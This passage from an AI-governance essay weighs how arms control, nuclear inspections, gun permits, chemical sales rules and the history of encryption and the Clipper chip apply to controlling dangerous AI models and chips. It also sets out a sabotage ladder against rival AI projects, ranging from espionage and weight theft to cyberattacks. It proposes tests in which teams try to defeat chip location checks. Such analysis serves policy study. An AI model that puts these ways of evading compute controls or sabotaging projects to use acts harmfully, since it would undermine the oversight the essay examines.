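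Finished models are much less like uranium. Unique identifiers helped inspectors because a missile can only be in one place, but copies of a model can be in a thousand. Hendrycks and colleagues compare leaked weights to a published "cookbook" for biological weapons, which nobody can withdraw. The comparison seems right, which is worrying because arms control has done worst with biological weapons. Controlling large training runs resembles nuclear arms control, but preventing a dangerous model from spreading once someone has it is more like controlling biological weapons.

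Scher also thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint. AI research leaves no equivalent of the radioactive dust that inspectors collect from a nuclear plant.

Civilian use makes the problem harder. The IAEA says only a few peaceful uses of nuclear technology involve material that someone could divert to a bomb. But the same AI chips can both answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model. Chemical factories are a closer comparison, and they have accommodated inspections reasonably well. However, the OPCW works from lists of chemicals, and nobody has a comparable list of dangerous computations.

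The largest difference between nuclear technology and AI may be the speed of change. The IAEA sorts possible routes to a bomb by how long they would take, and treats anything up to two years as "near term". In AI, the best models can become almost unrecognisable in two years. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. At the threefold yearly rate, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall by a factor of about 700 in that time.

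Even small corrections can take decades. In 2005 the IAEA's board said that an old form of agreement for countries with little nuclear material was a weakness in the system, and 13 states still had it in 2025. An AI agency would need to change its rules much faster, without waiting for every member to agree, but that is the kind of power that made Baruch's authority frightening.

### Deterrence by sabotage

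Governments that don't trust an international authority might still restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of the system or lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position, even without a treaty.

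They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spy on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly steal weights or spoil the training, for instance by making chips fail more often.
3. Openly use cyberattacks against data centres or their power plants.
4. Attack those sites physically.
5. Threaten other things that the rival values.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and make it take three to five times as long to build, but it would offer little protection because hackers and insiders could still reach it.

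The threat of sabotage may be a weaker deterrent than the nuclear threat it is modeled on. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, while a country whose AI project is sabotaged mainly loses the project. Suppose a government spends $50 billion on a system it values at $1 trillion. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of success, so to deter it, rivals would need a better than 95% chance of detecting the project and then stopping it. With a 95% chance of detecting it and a 95% chance of stopping it once detected, they would succeed only about 90% of the time.

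Detection is a serious difficulty, especially if a breakthrough takes few chips or looks like ordinary work. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them. They add that the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, which could help them avoid sabotaging harmless data centres. This is convincing for companies with thousands of employees, but much less so for a small military project whose staff leave their phones outside.

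Sabotage could also start a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this risk by making the escalation ladder clear in advance, relying mainly on cyberattacks, and building data centres far from cities. But some of their advice conflicts. They also say covert attacks are attractive, partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which hides the cause. A government that doesn't know it was attacked won't be deterred, and one whose training run fails by accident may retaliate against an innocent rival.

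Hendrycks and colleagues suggest collecting information on the professional activities of AI scientists. This is surveillance of named specialists by a foreign state, with no court to limit it. A spy who can watch a project can often steal its weights too, so spying meant to stop a dangerous system might spread it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that trying to keep out a superpower would be hopeless and self-defeating, partly because many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They would concentrate on keeping weights from terrorists, and they consider a public leak potentially much worse than theft by a rival state. That ranking is reasonable, but a company that foreign spies can easily infiltrate may not keep criminals out for long.

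MAIM also changes Coe and Vaynman's problem, because it depends on the vulnerability that they treat as a drawback of inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each could still retaliate. They want similar understandings that nobody will fortify data centres. Governments might accept this if they feared a rival's superintelligence more than an attack on their own computers.

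Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent for attacking an AI project. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. The bombing in 2025 did far more damage to the enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. A strike on an AI project could similarly destroy the data centre while a copy of the model survived somewhere unknown.

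### Evidence that would settle how far the analogy holds

Outsiders usually learn what inspectors missed only when a government falls or changes course, as happened in Iraq, the Soviet Union, South Africa, Libya and Syria. Sometimes what they learn supports the inspectors. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it became clear that the inspectors who had found no banned weapons were closer to the truth than the American and British governments.

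Historians could collect every case of this kind and record how many people and buildings each hidden programme used, how long it lasted, and whether inspectors, spies or informers found it first. The smallest programmes would matter most for AI, because if none with fewer than a hundred people was ever detected, the successes of arms control would offer little reassurance about small AI projects. The study should also include countries that were wrongly suspected, so that it measures false accusations as well as detections.

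The United States and China could also try the hidden-cluster test on each other, searching first with intelligence alone and then with inspectors who had to wait 108 hours at the gate. To measure how much inspections would weaken security, they could ask one team of experts to plan an attack on a data centre using only public information, and another to plan one using the inspectors' report as well. If the second team's plan were no better, governments would have less reason to refuse inspections.

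MAIM needs a different kind of trial, such as a war game in which officials from both countries manage rival AI projects and some training runs fail by accident, others because of sabotage. The organisers could record how often players blamed the wrong cause and how far they escalated before discovering the mistake.

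## What weapons control inside states shows

Arms control treaties bind governments, so if a dangerous AI system could run on hardware that millions of people own, domestic laws on things people already have would be a closer precedent. Governments have tried to control firearms, the ingredients of home-made bombs, and encryption, with quite different results.

| | Firearms in the US | Bomb ingredients in the EU | Encryption in the US, 1990s |
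|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Dealers run background checks; some states require a permit | The public needs a licence for strong chemicals; shops report suspicious sales | Exporters need a licence for strong encryption |
| Records | Dealers keep them until they close | Shops keep business customers' details | The government keeps licence files |
| Result | Permits probably reduce killings | Nobody can easily tell | Strong encryption spread anyway |
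| Effect on privacy | The law forbids a central registry of ordinary guns | Most shoppers leave no record | Privacy improved when the controls failed |

### Gun records without a gun registry

Since 1934, private owners of machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles have had to register them with the federal government. For ordinary guns, Congress left the records with licensed dealers. If police find a gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) uses its serial number to identify the manufacturer, then the dealer, and finally the first buyer.

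The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) describes four laws that stop officials from combining gun records into a national registry. One denies funding for centralising dealers' records, and another forbids regulations that would create a registry. A third bars officials from using background checks to build one, and the fourth requires the FBI to destroy approved buyers' details within 24 hours.

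But dealers who close must send their records to the ATF, which held nearly 921 million by November 2021. Its staff can search them by serial number but not by name, and government auditors found in 2016 that this was legal. Tuccille (2026), in *The ATF Created a Backdoor Gun Registry. Lawmakers Want an Explanation*, argues that the collection could become a gun registry, because campaigners say the ATF has merely switched off the name search. The Congressional Research Service, however, says the records are images that text-recognition software can't read.

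On either account, the practical barrier to searching the records by name is mostly the time it would take to index them. If a clerk needed ten seconds to read each record, indexing them all would take about 1,300 working years, but an AI system that reads images could do it far sooner. A register of AI chips would therefore need a stronger safeguard than the lack of a search function.

Fear of a registry still affects policy. In May 2026, ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) proposed keeping the records for only 20 or 30 years. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published by the gun-control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) objects that more than 50,000 traces in 2025 relied on closed dealers' records over 20 years old. Williams (2026) reports in *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* that the department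 said in October it would stop broadly enforcing the registration of silencers and short-barrelled guns. A government can stop using such powers even after 92 years, though critics of state prevention usually worry that the powers will grow.

### Do permits reduce killings?

Some US states require a permit to buy a gun. Applicants usually have to visit a police agency, which checks state records as well as federal ones. Connecticut introduced permits for handguns in 1995, and Missouri repealed its 86-year-old permit law in 2007. These changes gave researchers something close to an experiment.

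Crime was also changing elsewhere, so simply comparing each state before and after the change would be misleading. Researchers therefore build a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier death rates match the real one's. Any gap between the two after 1995 is an estimate of the law's effect. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of this kind. One found 40% fewer firearm homicides in Connecticut than in the synthetic version up to 2005. Another found 15% fewer firearm suicides in Connecticut and 16% more in Missouri. McCourt and colleagues, who followed both states to 2017, found 28% fewer firearm homicides in Connecticut and 47% more in Missouri.

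These effects are large, but they come from only two states. To judge whether a gap could be luck, researchers pretend that each comparison state changed its law and count how many show a gap as large. With 39 comparison states, a state has a 1-in-40 chance of showing the largest gap by luck, so the test can't give stronger evidence than that. Degli Esposti and colleagues note that one academic co-wrote seven of the 17 studies. Researchers using a different method found a smaller fall in Connecticut's homicides and did not confirm the rise in Missouri's suicides.

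The lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, NRA-ILA (2020), objected that real and synthetic Missouri had different suicide rates even before the repeal. That would be a serious flaw, because the method depends on a good match. But the criticism appears to concern a study of suicide among young people, not the homicide studies. Statisticians who allowed for hidden differences between Missouri and other states still estimated 0.9 to 1.3 extra firearm homicides per 100,000 people. After the repeal, a larger share of the guns police found also came from Missouri dealers, as one would expect if the repeal had made guns easier to get locally.

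*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) supports the same conclusion with a wider comparison, using data from 48 states for 1976 to 2022. States that required permits for all guns had 18.3% fewer firearm homicides than the model otherwise predicted, with a 95% range from 1.9% to 32%. Background checks at the point of sale, without a permit requirement, made no detectable difference. Permits had no clear effect on killings without guns, which suggests that the difference did not just reflect a general fall in crime. Siegel concedes that states might adopt permits when their homicide rates are already low or falling.

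*Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* found 32.3% fewer hospital admissions for gun injuries after Maryland began requiring permits to buy handguns and 35.7% more after Missouri repealed its permit law, but no change in Michigan. RAND (2026), a research organisation that has reviewed 207 studies of gun policy, says it is now more confident that permit laws may reduce homicides. It still rates the support for this as only "limited evidence", according to the military news site We Are The Mighty.

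Laws that require a permit to buy a gun probably save lives, though it's hard to say how many. This is a reason to check buyers of AI chips before they go to a seller. Permits also reduce privacy, because the police learn who wants to buy a gun, and some states have built gun registries on their permit systems.

Effects of this size would still leave most of the risk from AI. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, cutting that chance by 18%, as in Siegel's estimate, would lower the risk over fifty years only from about 40% to 34%. Even a 40% cut, as in the early Connecticut study, would only lower it to 26%.

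### Guns that nobody sells

A check at the point of sale doesn't stop people from making their own guns. As of 2024, federal law let people make guns for their own use without serial numbers, and companies sold kits of nearly finished parts without background checks. Police sent about 1,600 home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The ATF extended its rules to many kits in 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2025. Kits are fairly easy to regulate because each one still has a seller.

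A 3D-printed gun may need only a file, a printer and some ordinary hardware. In 2013 a Texan group called Defense Distributed published plans for a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered the group to remove them because publishing them online might be an unlicensed arms export. By then people had downloaded the plans about 100,000 times. Later designs fire repeatedly and use parts from hardware shops. Makers still need skill and ammunition, which probably helps explain why factory-made guns remain much more common in crime.

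Home manufacture also weakens the old registry of machine guns. A coin-sized part can make an ordinary pistol fire automatically, and people can 3D-print that part too. The ATF recovered 5,454 such parts between 2017 and 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years.

### Shops that watch their customers

Bomb-makers can start with chemicals that other people use for cleaning, gardening or hobbies, so banning them all would be impractical. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) restricts the more dangerous ones by strength. For example, anyone can buy hydrogen peroxide of up to 12%. Members of the public need a licence for anything stronger, up to 35%, and governments may choose not to offer licences. Applicants have to pass a security screening that includes a criminal background check, according to EUbusiness.

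Shops and online marketplaces do much of the monitoring. They must report suspicious purchases, including attempted ones, to the authorities within 24 hours, and may refuse the sale. Business customers don't need a licence, but they have to show identification and explain what they want the chemicals for. Shops keep those details for 18 months. Shops and marketplaces earn nothing for a useful report, unlike the bounty hunters in Hanson's scheme.

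This protects privacy fairly well, because the authorities don't learn about ordinary purchases. But a cashier may judge a customer suspicious because of their accent. Someone also has to act on the reports. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, posed as a farmer to buy fertiliser for his bomb. Norwegian customs had given the security police his name months earlier, after a small purchase from a Polish chemical seller, but the police did not follow it up.

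It is hard to measure what the EU's rules have prevented. The European Commission lists attacks with home-made explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London's Parsons Green and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. All five happened under an earlier, looser version of the rules. At an average of one such attack a year, there would be a 5% chance of three years without one even if the new rules did nothing. Detecting a partial improvement would take much longer, and longer still for something as rare as an AI catastrophe.

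### Why the US failed to contain encryption

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Software companies typically sold foreigners a version with 40-bit keys and kept 128-bit keys for Americans. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try all 2^40 of the shorter keys in 18 minutes, but would need about 10^22 years for the longer ones.

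The controls failed mainly because anyone could copy the software. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. MIT Press published the source code as a book because the government did not stop exports of printed books, and readers abroad could scan it back into a computer. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and a federal court ruled that source code was speech.

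Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, so American companies lost business because of the controls. The government took commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products by several years. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export version, which developers had never fully removed.

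### The Clipper chip and its successors

In 1993 the government proposed to let people have strong encryption as long as the police could get around it. The Clipper chip, designed by the NSA, would have encrypted phone calls like this:

1. Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies each held half of it, and neither half was any use alone.
2. For every call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key. The chip sent a copy of the temporary key with the call, locked with the chip's own key.
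3. Police with legal authority could get both halves, unlock the temporary key and listen.

The NSA kept the cipher secret, so most experts couldn't check it. Foreigners also had little reason to buy a phone that American officials could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to keep the encryption and shut out the police. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the police's copy of the key was present, and a user could send random data until some of it passed. This took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes. Using the chip was voluntary, few people bought one, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

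Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites this history against proposals to build controls into AI chips. The post argues that a kill switch would be a "gift to hackers" and a single point of failure, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the post followed a summons from Chinese regulators, who were worried about tracking functions in Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia wanted to sell the chip in China, so it had a commercial reason to reassure them.

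The American proposal at issue was the Chip Security Act. Its supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill requires companies to verify where chips are, and that its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. The comparison with Clipper depends a good deal on which control one has in mind:

| | Clipper chip | Location check | Remote shut-off |
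|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority gains | The content of calls | A chip's rough location | The power to stop a chip |
| What a thief could do with the keys | Listen to calls | Make a chip seem to be somewhere else | Stop data centres, or keep banned ones running |
| How an owner could avoid it | Buy other encryption | Tamper with the chip or buy another make | Tamper with the chip or buy another make |

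Nvidia's objection is strong against a remote shut-off, since the same chips run in hospitals and air-traffic systems. It is much weaker against a location check, which doesn't read anyone's data or stop any machine, though any extra feature could contain a bug. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software for its customers, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether to make location checks mandatory.

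Blaze's discovery is also an awkward example for NVIDIA, because it let owners escape the government's control rather than letting hackers listen to calls. The greater risk for an AI treaty may also be that owners escape control, since a state with thousands of chips can spend years taking them apart in private. But a compulsory control on AI chips would be much harder to avoid than Clipper, for which a programmer could write a substitute in a few weeks. Almost nobody can make a substitute for an H100, though avoiding the control could become easier once other countries make enough good chips of their own.

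### A right to compute

Some American legislators now want to protect computing from this kind of control. Montana's governor signed a bill to do so on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws, calls Montana's the first in the world.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives the right to compute from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Government restrictions that infringe those rights by limiting people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act defines computing resources very broadly, including hardware, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning.

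Preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, so a court would probably focus on whether the law was narrowly tailored. It might uphold a licence requirement for sixteen H100s, but probably not one for every gaming card. The word "lawful" could also matter. A state might argue that the act no longer protects dangerous training once the state has made it a crime, though the right would mean very little if that argument always worked.

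The act binds only Montana's state and local governments, and by its own terms does not override federal law. It therefore couldn't block a national ban or a treaty, and its importance is more political than legal. Congress passed the main ban on a gun registry in 1986, when tens of millions of Americans already owned guns. A register of powerful chips would probably face less resistance now, while companies own most of them, than after they become common in homes.

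### Which case AI resembles

Large computing clusters are most like registered machine guns, because there are few enough for a government to list them without watching the public. Training AI across many small clusters could make that list less effective, much as 3D-printed gun parts make the gun registry less effective.

The EU's chemical rules are a better guide to controlling small clusters. Thousands of buyers have good reasons to want sixteen chips, but they have to buy or rent them from a company that can ask questions and report odd answers. However, a chip lasts for years, while a bomb uses up its ingredients, so each new bomb requires another purchase that a shop might notice. Chip sellers might therefore need to keep records for longer and report resales, which would make the system more like gun control.

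A ban can't retrieve model weights that people have already downloaded, just as it can't retrieve copies of encryption software or the files for printed guns. The spread of encryption turned out fairly well, but encryption mainly protects its users, so this isn't much reassurance about dangerous models. Checks by hardware sellers could still help control the largest models, but not any that can run on a gaming card.

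### Tests of the comparison

Governments could test whether chip sellers can report suspicious customers as chemical shops do, by having investigators pose as such customers and try to buy sixteen H100s or rent them for a month. If sellers reported all of 60 such orders, their true miss rate would probably be below 5%. If most sellers asked no questions, the chemical rules would be a poor model for chips until that changed.

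The price of smuggled chips would show how much the controls hinder people who can't buy legally. The controls would be a serious obstacle if these buyers paid five times the legal price, but a permit system would mostly burden honest buyers if smuggled chips cost only 10% more. Governments could also introduce permits at different times in different places, as American states did with guns. They could then compare how many illegally used chips inspectors find and how recently a legal dealer sold them, and should not wait for catastrophes to measure the effect.

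A developer could publish the weights of a harmless model, withdraw them after a month and ask every host to delete them. Researchers would then count the remaining copies and measure how long an ordinary user took to find one. If it took minutes, the comparison with encryption would be right. If it took weeks, withdrawal might at least give defenders some time.

Chip controls need to be tested with attacks like the one Blaze made on the Clipper chip. A government could give independent teams a few hundred chips with location checks and a year to work on them, and offer a large prize for making a chip in one country appear to be in another.
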